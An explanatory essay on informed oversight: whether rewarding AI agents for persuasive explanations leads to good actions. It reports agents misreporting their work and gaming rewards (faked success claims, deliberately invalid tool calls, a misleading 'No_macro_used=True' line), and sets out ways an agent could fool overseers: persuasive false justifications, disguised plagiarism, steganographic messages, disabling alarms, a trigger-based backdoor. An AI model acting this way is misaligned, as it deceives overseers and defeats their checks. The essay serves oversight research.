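# Explanations that AI agents give for their actions, and whether rewarding persuasive ones leads to correct behaviour

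## What is an explanation given alongside an action, and who is it for?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and outputs text) with access to tools, so some of its output runs as commands on a computer. Coding agents are the most familiar kind. When a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it may take hundreds of steps, such as reading and editing files, running tests and installing software. Few people follow every step. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the agent's own write-up often becomes the main account of what it changed.

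An explanation is any text that an agent outputs with an action to help an overseer, either a person or another AI system, evaluate that action. Some products build explanations into the agent's tools. For example, OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* defines a tool that Codex, the company's coding agent, uses to run commands. The tool has one field for the command and another for a "justification", a single sentence on why to run it. Codex fills in the justification only when it requests permissions beyond its usual limits.

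### The set-up

The agent sees a situation x and outputs an action y and an explanation z. The action has a true value U(x, y), which is how good its consequences would be by the overseer's own standards. The overseer cannot look up U, so it returns a score B(x, y, z) as a stand-in. The letters B and U come from Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety. *Informed oversight* warns that even an overseer smarter than the agent may estimate U badly, because the agent may have thought of things while choosing y that the overseer never did.

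The explanation z appears in B but not in U, because it changes only what the overseer believes about the action and has no effect on the disk.

Suppose a programmer's disk is full and she asks a coding agent to free some space. The agent asks permission to delete a directory named old_build. Even a mundane request like this can go badly wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and deletions made up 39% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks among them. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line treats "~" as shorthand for that directory. The permission prompt doesn't help much by itself, since it shows the command but not its effect.

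We can illustrate this with invented numbers. If old_build holds only compiled files, which the computer can recreate, deleting it is mildly useful, so U = 1. If it also holds the only copy of a month's measurements, U = −10. The programmer has not looked inside and thinks the harmless case is 90% likely, so she estimates U as 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1 and would narrowly refuse. Suppose old_build does contain the measurements. Here are three things the agent might write.

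- "old_build holds 40 GB of compiled files and a folder of June measurements with no backup." Her estimate falls to −10, which is the truth. This explanation is *informative*: it brings B closer to U. It also costs the agent its approval.
- "Clearing out stale build files is standard practice and completely safe." If this reassures her to the point of 99% confidence, her estimate rises to 0.89, and she approves the loss of the measurements. The explanation is *persuasive*: it raises B whether or not the action deserves it.
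- "I output this command because, given my training, it was a likely continuation of our conversation." That is a *faithful* explanation, in that it describes how the agent really chose the action. But it holds equally for every command the agent ever outputs, so her estimate stays at −0.1.

The labels can overlap. If the directory had held only compiled files, the soothing sentence about standard practice would have moved her estimate from −0.1 to 0.89 when the truth was 1, and it would have counted as informative, but only by luck. If the agent writes the same sentence about nine harmless directories and one full of measurements, the average squared gap between B and U rises from about 10.9 to 11.9. So whether an explanation informs depends on what the agent would have written if the facts had been different, which is rarely clear from a single case.

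An explanation can help the programmer even though she could open the directory herself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives a good reason from decision theory. A perfectly rational reader who already had all of x would gain nothing from a z that restates part of it, but real readers have limited time and attention. An explanation helps them when it lets them find the truth with less effort than the raw material would take, or when it lets them judge whether a recommendation is correct. Reading one sentence about the June measurements takes far less effort than going through 40 GB of files, but it saves that effort only if the sentence varies with what is in the directory.

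Persuasiveness is a separate quality, and designers sometimes want it. *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents* (2021) describes software that advises a user which of two meetings to attend. The paper distinguishes an explanation's clarity (whether it is satisfying, detailed and complete) from its persuasiveness, which it defines as how likely the explanation is to convince the user to follow the suggestion. It lists persuasiveness among the agent's goals. This is reasonable, since good advice is useful only if someone follows it, but an explanation can also be persuasive when the advice is bad.

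### What the overseer can check

People use the word "explanation" for several kinds of text, and an overseer can check some of them against the facts much more fully than others.

| Kind of text | Example from the directory case | What the overseer can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Justification: why the action is good | "Nothing in the project uses old_build, and a rebuild takes ten minutes." | The files, if she looks; the rebuild, if she tries it |
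| Account of the process: how the agent chose the action | "I listed directories by size and took the largest one that seemed unused." | The log, for the listing; nothing, for "seemed unused" |
| Report after the fact: what the agent did | "Deleted old_build, then ran the tests. All pass." | The log of commands and the state of the disk |
| Visible reasoning: what the model writes before it answers | "Disk full. old_build is big, name suggests it's stale. Delete." | The disk, for the facts; nothing, for whether these thoughts led to the command |

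Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, distinguish explanations that help a user deal with an agent's mistake afterwards from explanations given in advance, which let the user prevent it. A justification is the second kind, but because it comes early, much of it is about the future or about what matters to the user, and neither can be checked against a file on the disk.

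Reports written after an action are the easiest to check, because the agent's software records every command. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' claims with these records. One agent wrote "All tests pass," but none of the twelve actions in its log ran a test, though some searched the text of the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push.

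Researchers have checked agents' reports against their actions at scale and found many of the reports misleading or unsupported. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks in which every file fitted within the amount of text the model could take in at once. It counted a file as covered if even one line unique to that file reached the agent. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final response was misleading because it either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports from real programming sessions. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users reported, 10.3% involved an agent misstating its own actions.

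None of this requires an intention to deceive. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. They take this as a sign that the agent knew no more than the user about what the command had done. To avoid guessing about intent, Smyth and colleagues tested whether the agent had done the work it reported.

Records have limits too. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and left 56 unclassified because they could not tell from the logs what state the work had been in. A report that an overseer could check is also no safer than any other if the overseer does not check it.

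Accounts of the process and visible reasoning are harder to check, because a log records each command but not the reason for it. Smyth and colleagues make a similar distinction between an agent that overclaims, which misreports its actions, and unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out what drove the answer and can't be exposed by the agent's tool records. Visible reasoning also differs from the other kinds of explanation in its purpose, since the model writes it to reach an answer rather than to inform an overseer. Once the overseer's score depends on this reasoning, training can shape it like any other text.

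### Approving an action and rewarding an agent

An overseer's score can do two quite different jobs.

When the programmer clicks "approve", she decides whether one command runs. Her click doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. If a soothing sentence persuades her to approve the command, she loses her measurements, but the agent doesn't become more likely to write such a sentence to the next user. The click is often close to automatic. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and some companies now let a second AI system do the approving.

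In training, the score changes the agent, usually through reinforcement learning. The model receives a situation and outputs an action, perhaps with an explanation. A person, another model or an automatic test turns the result into a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that outputs which scored better than expected become more likely and those which scored worse become less likely. Over many repetitions, the model moves towards whatever earns the highest average reward. If the reward is the overseer's score, that is the average of B(x, y, z), and U plays no part in the calculation. The reward also contains no information about why an output scored well, so the adjustment favours the whole of a successful output, including the wording of z as well as the choice of y.

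An overseer who clicks to approve an agent's action may also be training the agent, even if she thinks she is only granting permission. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with AI built in, gives users a version of its coding model, converts their responses into rewards, retrains the model and releases the new version, all in about five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that after such training users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor had earlier trained its autocomplete model in a similar loop, and the new version made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

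An agent can be disposed to get past a permission prompt even if nobody ever rewarded it for winning permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat approval as one more obstacle.

Training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including behaviour that exploits errors in how the reward is computed. This is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, the coding model. Their system used to discard any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Later, when part of the reward depended on its edits, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because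 it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers fixed both problems by changing how they computed the reward.

The second of those hacks consisted of words. A clarifying question looks like diligence, and sometimes it is. Yang and colleagues cite a cruder example, a model meant to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI judge but not its accuracy. How well this works depends on the judge. Yang and colleagues also cite tests with a version of GPT-4 in which one fixed persuasive reply, with no information about the task, won less than 1% of comparisons. A specific, plausible but wrong reason for deleting a directory is much harder to detect than empty praise of one's own work.

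Jackson and colleagues are not very worried about reward hacking in the long run. They argue that real users have work to finish and are hard to fool, and that if the reward truly captures what users want, a model that earns more of it is by definition a better model. That is correct, but the reward may not capture what users want. An agent whose reward depends on its explanation, z, can earn more by finding a better action or by finding a better explanation for the same action. It is unclear whether rewarding an agent for convincing its overseer leads it to act well. Good actions may be easier to defend, so that the agent mostly learns to be right, or explanations may be easier to improve than actions.

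## Why not simply reject actions the overseer does not understand?

An overseer who fears that an agent will talk her into bad decisions can give a low score to any action she does not understand, however good the explanation. The agent would then gain nothing from such actions during training, and she would not need a theory of which explanations to trust.

An overseer who rejects every action she does not understand would reject many good ones, and she could still miss the actions she most needs to catch, because those may not puzzle her. Both points come from the *informed oversight problem*, which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano posed in 2016. Informed oversight means that the overseer knows everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. Christiano argued that an overseer can lack some of this knowledge even if she is smarter than the agent.

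### How a cleverer overseer can know less

The standard example is plagiarism. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that writes novels and is less intelligent than the person who grades them. The system can copy an existing novel and reword it by some simple rule, so that a text search finds nothing. Anyone who compared the two books would see the copying at once, but they would need to know which book was copied. The system has that information and the grader doesn't, and her greater intelligence is of little help without it.

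A hypothetical example shows how wide this gap can be. Suppose a library holds 10¹⁸ novels, all of them good, and the only way to read one is to give its call number k to an oracle O, which returns the text O(k). The agent's task is to write a good new novel.

- The intended method is to write drafts until one passes the overseer's test of quality. Say that one draft in a million does.
- The cheat is to pick any call number and hand in O(k). This takes a single query, and the result passes the test because every book in the library is good.
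- The overseer suspects cheating and can afford a thousand times as much work as the honest method takes. She runs the quality test, then looks up a billion call numbers to see whether any of them returns the novel in front of her. Her chance of finding it is one in a billion.

If the agent gave the overseer the call number, she could settle the matter with a single query. The number is only eighteen digits long, but she has almost no hope of finding it herself.

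Rejecting actions she does not understand would not help the overseer here. She reads the copied novel, follows the plot, likes it and finds nothing obscure in it, so the rule gives her no reason to reject it.

Taylor and colleagues add a more extreme example, which they admit is less plausible. One system draws pictures of cats, and a more intelligent system oversees it to make sure it isn't sending messages to a third. The first system can encrypt a message with the third's public key and hide it in the lowest-order bits of the image, which would look like random noise even without a message. Without the private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell which pictures contain messages. It could wipe those bits from every picture, but only if it had thought of that channel in advance. Taylor and colleagues are concerned more generally that a system's behaviour can differ from what its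 designers intended in many ways that are hard to detect, and that some of those differences will be harmful.

They also distinguish informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems when human feedback is hard to get. Informed oversight can fail even when feedback is easy to get, because the agent is complex and may be deceptive. For example, the grader could spend a month on the copied novel and still give it full marks because they missed the copying.

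Some readers of Christiano's work wondered why the problem mattered, since plagiarised fiction is not much of a disaster. Computer security is a more serious example. Suppose a company gives its agent a high reward whenever it appears that nobody has attacked the network. Training then favours any action after which the company concludes that there was no attack, whether the agent stopped the attackers or disabled the alarms. Even if the company records all network traffic, it may learn almost nothing from the record, because an attack can look like harmless traffic to someone who doesn't know what to look for. This can happen without anyone building malice into the agent. It learns about networks in training because that knowledge helps it earn reward, and it can use the same knowledge to disable the alarms.

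### What rejection gives up

Someone who favours rejecting actions that puzzle the overseer can grant that this limits the agent to the overseer's level, and hope to raise that level later. Christiano's own training scheme, *iterated amplification*, seems to offer a way. The overseer works with the help of many copies of the current agent, which makes her more capable. She trains a better agent, then works with copies of that one, and so on.

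Christiano doubts that rejecting these actions solves the problem. Some actions reliably turn out well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thinks people depend on such regularities all the time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagined an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument the overseer can't understand. The overseer can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse and end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do". By the time amplification has made her capable enough to follow that argument, the agent will also be more capable and will propose new designs for reasons that are even harder to understand.

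The programmer with the full disk was right to refuse when the directory was 90% likely to be harmless, since deleting it was then worth −0.1 on average. If the agent improves until 99% of the directories it proposes are harmless, the average rises to 0.89, and she loses that much, on average, each time she refuses. So an overseer who rejects actions they don't understand loses little while agents are unreliable but more as agents improve, which is also when their actions become harder to follow.

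The case against rejecting these actions is as much about competition as safety. Taylor and colleagues, citing Christiano, warn that if alignment techniques do not scale with intelligence, large gaps will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. A developer who rejects every action the overseer does not understand has to compete with developers who don't. This objection does not apply to a developer who is willing to accept a weaker agent, which is a sensible choice for some jobs. For example, an agent does not need to delete a home directory for reasons its overseer cannot understand.

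MONA, a recent method related to the rejection rule, seems promising for this reason. David Lindner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, described it on the podcast AXRP (2025). The agent earns reward for each step according to how useful an overseer expects the step to be, and later results do not affect the reward for earlier steps. Reward hacks that take several steps usually need some preparation, which Lindner expects to look very strange to a human evaluator. She may not work out what the hack is, but she will see no reason to reward the step. This makes MONA a good defence against hacks with visibly odd preparations, but it is much less effective against an agent that copies a novel, because she would see no odd step.

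### Judging by results, or as if the idea were her own

Christiano argues that the overseer can't avoid the original problem by checking that an action works instead of understanding why it works. The result may only look good, and the agent may know why when she doesn't. For example, the company whose alarms stayed silent thought its defences had worked.

A long record of success helps less than one would expect. One hypothesis is that an agent's claims are always true, and another is that they are true whenever someone can check them. Both predict that every check will succeed, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand successful checks don't change the odds between them. The overseer can still have good reason to favour the first hypothesis, because it is simpler and most processes cannot tell which of their outputs someone will check. That reason disappears if the agent makes true claims in order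 to earn trust that it will use later.

The overseer could also study the data that trained the agent. Part of the agent's advantage is that its weights have absorbed patterns from an enormous number of past cases, while she comes to each new action with only what she already knew. Giving her the same data would narrow the gap, but she might not learn everything from it that the agent did. Christiano takes her access to the data as a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but he doesn't think that access alone solves it.

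It is also unclear what "understand" should mean. Every action has some consequences that the overseer foresees and others that she doesn't. The programmer understands what it is to delete a directory, but she may not know that a colleague's script reads from it every Friday. If she rejected every action with unforeseen consequences, she would reject everything. If she instead rejected only actions that *feel* obscure, she would reward the agent for making its actions feel clear, which it could easily do with a confident, well-written explanation.

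A cleverer version of the proposal avoids the word "understand". The overseer asks how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She will sometimes approve something harmful, but she would have made such mistakes without an agent too. Christiano replies that the two situations differ, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan herself normally knows why it should succeed. The exceptions are plans she finds by luck or with a very powerful search, and he regards powerful searches as dangerous for the same reason that agents are.

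The more plans an agent searches through, the more likely it is to find one that fools the overseer, even if her judgement is no worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand would fool her, and that these plans look slightly better to her than any honest plan. If she takes the first plan that occurs to her, she is fooled 0.1% of the time. If an agent searches through 10,000 plans and proposes the one she would like best, it will propose a misleading plan whenever there is at least one among them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

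The objection is still partly right. An administrator who tries fixes until an alarm stops, and then uses the successful fix everywhere, may only have found a way to break the alarm. She has searched, without any AI, for a fix that passes an imperfect test. An agent can therefore make a rare kind of error routine, though the error is not wholly new.

Training the agent to imitate what the overseer would do, instead of rewarding it for what she likes, would avoid the search for approval. Christiano's objection is again about competition. He expects reinforcement learning to produce more capable agents, and a safe method that cannot match them may go unused. Whether imitation has to fall behind remains open in this argument, because if the amplified overseer can already demonstrate the behaviour she wants, it isn't obvious what reinforcement learning would add.

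### Adding an explanation as a hint

The other half of the proposal is to have the agent explain each action, so that the overseer can use the explanation as a hint. Christiano himself had suggested much the same thing. Taylor and colleagues describe his idea as a system that outputs an action along with a "report" to help the overseer evaluate it. For a story, the report could list the literary works that the story refers to or copies from. In the library model, the report would be the call number, which would solve the overseer's problem.

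Christiano sees two difficulties. One is that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is *bad*, and an agent rewarded for approval has no incentive to give it. The agent that copied a novel earns more reward by writing a paragraph about its influences than by admitting the copying. This line of thought leads to debate, in which a second agent is rewarded for pointing out the faults, though Christiano adds that the question then becomes whether debate works.

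The other difficulty would remain even if the agent were perfectly willing to explain itself. Agents know some things because of complicated regularities in their training data, and a hint may not be enough to convey them. A copied novel has one source, which the agent can name. But suppose a security agent has learned from millions of network logs that a certain rhythm of traffic tends to come before trouble. No single log shows this, and the agent may be unable to describe the rhythm. It could write "this pattern is risky", but the overseer would still have to decide whether to believe it.

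The overseer needs only the facts the agent knows that are relevant to how good the action is, which can be much less demanding than understanding everything about the agent. For example, a straight line fitted to data probably contains no information that a careful person with the same data would lack, even if she would have struggled to choose its slope by hand.

It is also unclear what form a report should take. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not messages hidden in a picture. Taylor and colleagues point out that designers would need a report format open-ended enough to reveal both of these offences and others that nobody had considered. They want the report to be as informative as possible even when that lowers the action's score, which means training the agent on a mixture of two objectives, one for the action and one for the report.

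William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tried instead to design rewards that would lead an agent to avoid forbidden actions even when they are hard to recognise. His solution assumes that the designers can describe a set of possible advice to the overseer that always contains at least one piece that would expose the concealment, and that the agent correctly models the changed rewards.

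Both assumptions matter a great deal in the library. The set of advice is easy to describe there because it is the list of call numbers, but in most real tasks nobody has such a list. Detection is also extremely rare. If the overseer's billion lookups expose a copied novel one time in a billion, the penalty has to be more than a billion times what the agent gains by copying. An agent that learned only from experience would almost certainly never receive that penalty, so it would have to infer the penalty from its model of the rewards.

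Christiano does not think that rewarding an agent for convincing the overseer "obviously" incentivises the right behaviour, even if the agent may offer an explanation, and he says that nobody has a particular argument that it would. This leaves open that it might work quite well in practice. He denies only that anyone should assume so, and the copied novel seems enough to justify that.

### An agent with a hidden plan

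In a more sinister example, an agent searches through all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal, looks good to the overseer and has a normal explanation. It then outputs that plan and explanation. The proposal's low score for confusing actions doesn't stop the agent, because it has already discarded the confusing plans. Asking for an explanation doesn't stop it either, because it searched for a plan that had a plausible one.

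A natural reply is that training would remove such an agent. A slightly different agent would give a little more weight to looking good and a little less to the malicious goal, so it would get slightly more approval. Training would move towards that agent, and further steps of the same kind would eventually remove the malicious goal.

In theory this is right, but reinforcement learning does not guarantee that training finds the best possible agent. It can settle on one that merely scores well, and that agent may itself be searching for ways to achieve a goal nobody gave it. Researchers call such an agent an *inner optimizer*. The reply also assumes that the malicious goal reduces the approval the agent receives. If many plans look equally good to the overseer and the agent uses its hidden goal only to choose among them, slightly different agents score no better, so training puts no pressure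 on the agent to drop the goal.

Even if the reply succeeds completely, the result is an agent that aims only to look good to the overseer. This is a concern because an agent that optimises hard enough for a favourable evaluation will find faults in the evaluator, such as bugs in its code or situations too unfamiliar for it to judge.

It is harder to say how much of this applies when the overseer is the stronger party. Lobbyists and spies get bad plans past intelligent people, but they usually know things that their targets don't, and their targets are short of time. In iterated amplification, the overseer has the advantages of seeing everything the agent sees and having more computing power. The hidden-plan example does not prove that an agent would overcome these advantages. The library shows only that they are not enough by themselves.

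In theory, an overseer who knows whatever the agent knows would be enough. Christiano later developed this idea under the name *universality*, and the Alignment Newsletter, in which Rohin Shah summarised AI safety research, sets out the argument. Let the overseer's reward for an action a be her expectation of its true value, r(a) = E[U(a)]. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher reward. If it chooses a₁ over a₂, then the overseer believes that a₁ is better. If she is universal, meaning that we would trust her beliefs over the agent's and over our own, then we should believe it too. The copied novel gets a low score because the agent knows it was copied, so the overseer knows too.

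The argument assumes an overseer who knows everything the agent knows, but does not show how to build one, which is the difficult part. It also covers only what the agent knows at the time. The Alignment Newsletter gives the example of an agent whose policy is to behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has yet found its two prime factors. Throughout training, this agent behaves well and has no harmful plan in mind. An overseer who knew everything the agent knew would correctly approve every action until the factors appeared.

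## What happens when one reward pays for both the action and the explanation?

The agent that copied a novel had the one fact its overseer needed, but it would have lost approval by giving it to her. In the 2016 essay that posed the informed oversight problem, Christiano considered paying the agent for such facts. The agent outputs an action y and an explanation z, and its reward is

B(x, y, z) + λ · Info(x, y, z).

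B is the overseer's score for the action after she has read the explanation, and Info is a score for how informative the explanation is. The designers choose λ, which sets how much weight informativeness gets relative to approval. When λ = 0, the agent's reward depends only on approval.

Rewarding information requires a way to measure it. *FaithLens* (2025) offers one workable measure. Its model decides whether a document supports a claim and explains the verdict. The explanation earns a reward if a weaker model, given the document, the claim and the explanation, then reaches the right answer. This works because the researchers already have the right answers for their training data. Christiano's overseer doesn't have the right answers, so she has to judge for herself how much an explanation has taught her.

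### Why no value of λ works

Suppose the overseer asks for an original essay. The agent can write one, or it can copy a good essay from a library and reword it. If it copies, its explanation can name the source or leave it out. Here are some invented scores:

| What the agent hands in | B | Info | Total reward | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original essay | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
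| Plagiarised essay, source hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plagiarised essay, source disclosed | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 + λ | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The plagiarised essay gets 0.9 when the overseer doesn't know it was copied, because its real author writes better than the agent does. The original essay gets no Info because the agent has nothing to reveal. If the agent says "I wrote this myself", it only repeats what the overseer already assumed, and she can't check it.

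Hiding the source and disclosing it earn the same reward when 0.9 = 0.1 + λ, which gives λ = 0.8. The agent hides the source when λ is below 0.8 and discloses it when λ is above 0.8. It plagiarises at every value of λ, because the hidden copy always earns 0.9 and the original essay always earns 0.6.

At small λ, approval outweighs honesty, which is a familiar failure. The failure at large λ is stranger, because the agent chooses a bad action in order to have something to reveal. A commenter on Arbital's entry describes such actions as "optimized to be info-rich". The overseer isn't fooled in this case, and she can throw the essay away. But she has trained an agent that looks for misdeeds to disclose, and she still doesn't have the original essay she wanted.

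Experiments with combined rewards show a milder conflict. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions from retrieved evidence, and varied the weight on a reward for faithfulness to that evidence. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 increased the faithfulness score from 58.7 to 82.6, and accuracy rose slightly, from 74.56% to 75.12%. At a weight of 1, faithfulness reached 86.2, but the model began to hedge and accuracy fell to 74.05%. The accuracy differences are small, but a moderate weight seems to have helped both faithfulness and accuracy.

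*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports less success with an equal mixture. When a model was trained on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for faithful reasoning, the faithfulness reward rose more slowly than when it was used alone, and the correctness reward stagnated. The trained model often did worse than the untrained one on both correctness and faithfulness.

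Neither experiment tests Christiano's argument directly, because both rewarded correct answers, and a model can't get that reward by hiding a fault from an overseer. But the experiments suggest that the right λ depends on the task, and that adding two good rewards can teach a model less than either would alone. The problem is worse in the essay example, because there is no right λ.

### If the honest essay can earn Info too

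Christiano allowed one exception, for cases where the agent can give a full account of how it wrote the original essay and the overseer can verify it. The original essay then earns Info 1 as well, for a total of 0.6 + λ. That is 0.5 more than the disclosed copy earns at every λ, and more than the hidden copy's 0.9 at every λ above 0.3. The designers could therefore use any large λ without having to choose it carefully.

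So the scheme works if good actions are as easy to explain as bad ones, which they sometimes are. In one of Arbital's examples, an agent fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and the overseer can't tell whether its numbers belong to a full solution. The agent can attach the full solution as its explanation. Arbital contrasts this with the cat pictures that might hide a message. As the commenter points out, a short proof can show that such a picture is bad but not that it is good.

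Originality raises the same problem as the picture. An agent can prove that an essay is plagiarised by naming the book it was copied from, but to prove that it is original, the agent would have to rule out every book in the library. It could offer its notes and drafts as evidence instead, but an agent that copied the essay can write those too. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model which reads only text has no access to the computation behind it, so it can't distinguish real reasoning from a rationalisation written afterwards.

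The example shows how much damage a good forgery does. Say that a plagiarist's fake drafts earn a fraction q of the full Info score without arousing suspicion. The hidden copy now earns 0.9 + λq, and the original essay wins only if

λ > 0.3 / (1 − q).

If the fake earns half the Info score, λ has to exceed 0.6, and if it earns 90%, λ has to exceed 3. A larger λ can therefore make up for an overseer who is sometimes fooled, but if the overseer can't tell the fake from a true account at all, the plagiarist wins at every λ.

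An honest account might still be incomplete, so the overseer has to check that each statement is true and that the agent left out nothing important. A log of every file the agent opened would help with both checks, but it would not show an essay the agent had learned from during training.

### A second model that writes the explanation

The conflict arises because one agent chooses both the action and the explanation, and gets a single reward for the pair. Christiano's next idea was to give the explaining to someone else:

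1. The agent reads the situation x and outputs an action y.
2. A second model, the extractor, examines the agent's internal computation and writes the explanation z.
3. The overseer reads z and scores y.
4. Training rewards the agent for approval, B, and the extractor for information, Info.

The extractor is not rewarded for approval, so it discloses a source whenever it can find one. If it always finds the source of a plagiarised essay, the agent's reward is 0.1 for plagiarising and 0.6 for writing an original essay. The agent therefore writes the original essay, whatever the value of λ.

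The outcome now depends on whether the extractor can find the source. The agent only has to use what it has learned, while the extractor has to locate that knowledge in the agent's weights and put it into words. Training also makes the extractor's task harder, because the agent gets a reward of 0.9 each time the extractor misses a copied source. This reinforces whatever way of copying the extractor failed to read, whether or not the agent planned it.

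Five years later, Christiano returned to the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras will show after a sequence of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine on screen while something terrible happens. The model may represent the tampering internally, and the question is how to train it to report the tampering.

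There is good evidence that the choice of extractor matters. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". They then trained models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama model of similar size and 8.9% for untrained Qwen. A trained copy also did better than a much larger model at describing internal states. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained copy scored 49.7 out of 100, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored at most 33.8.

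Li and colleagues attribute this to "privileged access", an advantage that a model has in explaining its own internals. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the pattern follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format while any other model has to learn to translate it. On this view, the pattern is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. If the advantage does come from a shared format, that could help Christiano's purposes, because the designers can get most of it by starting the extractor as a copy of the agent.

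Anthropic does this at full scale in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of its internal state (a long list of numbers) into a paragraph of text, and another copy to turn the text back into the numbers. The reward is higher when the reconstructed numbers are closer to the originals. This reward is a clever substitute for Info because it needs no answer key.

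The method has revealed something very like a hidden source. During training, a user told the model Claude Mythos Preview not to use macros, a kind of coding shortcut. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The extracted text described that line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's visible output didn't mention this.

But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the extractor also made false claims about the model's input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, so the researchers look for repeated themes in the output and check those themes by other methods.

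*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, shows that rewarding reconstruction does not ensure that explanations are true. It describes two extractors trained on a small model, one starting from sensible descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. By the end of training, the first accounted for 70% of the variation in the internal states and the second for 68%, so their rewards were almost the same, yet 99.3% of the second extractor's claims were implausible. The first extractor also got worse, with plausible claims falling from 21% to 7.6%. One likely reason for the similar scores is that both extractors quoted the last word of the text correctly, which alone helps a great deal with reconstruction. Anthropic's extractor for a much larger model was considerably more accurate, so these figures may not carry over.

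All of these extractors also had an easier task than Christiano's would, because the model they studied stayed fixed while they learned. Nobody was training that model to win approval from an overseer who read the extractor's output, so it was under no pressure to become harder to read.

### Splitting the training signal

Christiano's other idea is to keep a single agent, which has the best access to its own knowledge, and split the training signal instead. The agent outputs both y and z, but the training algorithm adjusts the agent's choice of y only according to B and of z only according to Info.

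Under the split, if the essay is plagiarised, an explanation z earns 1 for disclosing the source and 0 for hiding it. Disclosure loses the overseer's approval, but that doesn't affect the reward for z, because z gets no credit for B. Training therefore moves the agent towards disclosure. The overseer still reads z before she scores the action y, so a plagiarised essay with its source disclosed earns 0.1 and an original one earns 0.6. Training therefore moves the agent towards the original essay. With the single sum, the agent could earn 0.9 by plagiarising and hiding the source, but under the split, hiding the source is a choice about z and earns 0.

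Christiano doubted that this would work. One reason for doubt is that the same weights produce both outputs, although the rewards are separate. An adjustment that makes well-received essays more likely therefore also changes how the agent writes explanations. Suppose the agent has two ways to copy, and its explanations happen to disclose the source for only one of them. The other way earns B = 0.9, so training on y favours it. The agent has then drifted towards actions that it explains badly, even though no part of the reward was for concealing anything. Training on Info counteracts this only if the agent sometimes happens to include the missing disclosure and is rewarded for it.

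*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), a later paper on a more general problem, helps explain what the split can and can't guarantee. It considers systems that can earn reward by influencing something they should leave alone, such as a recommendation system that makes its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to them. The paper proposes training the agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the users' tastes. The calculation gives those tastes the values they would have had if the agent had taken some default action.

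The resulting agent has no incentive to change anyone's tastes, but it may still change them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the protected thing to be "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands any amount of fumbling. Proving that a real system is stable remains an open challenge. Designers also need a causal model they trust, because they can't measure how much of an effect travels along a particular path from experiments alone, except over a single time step.

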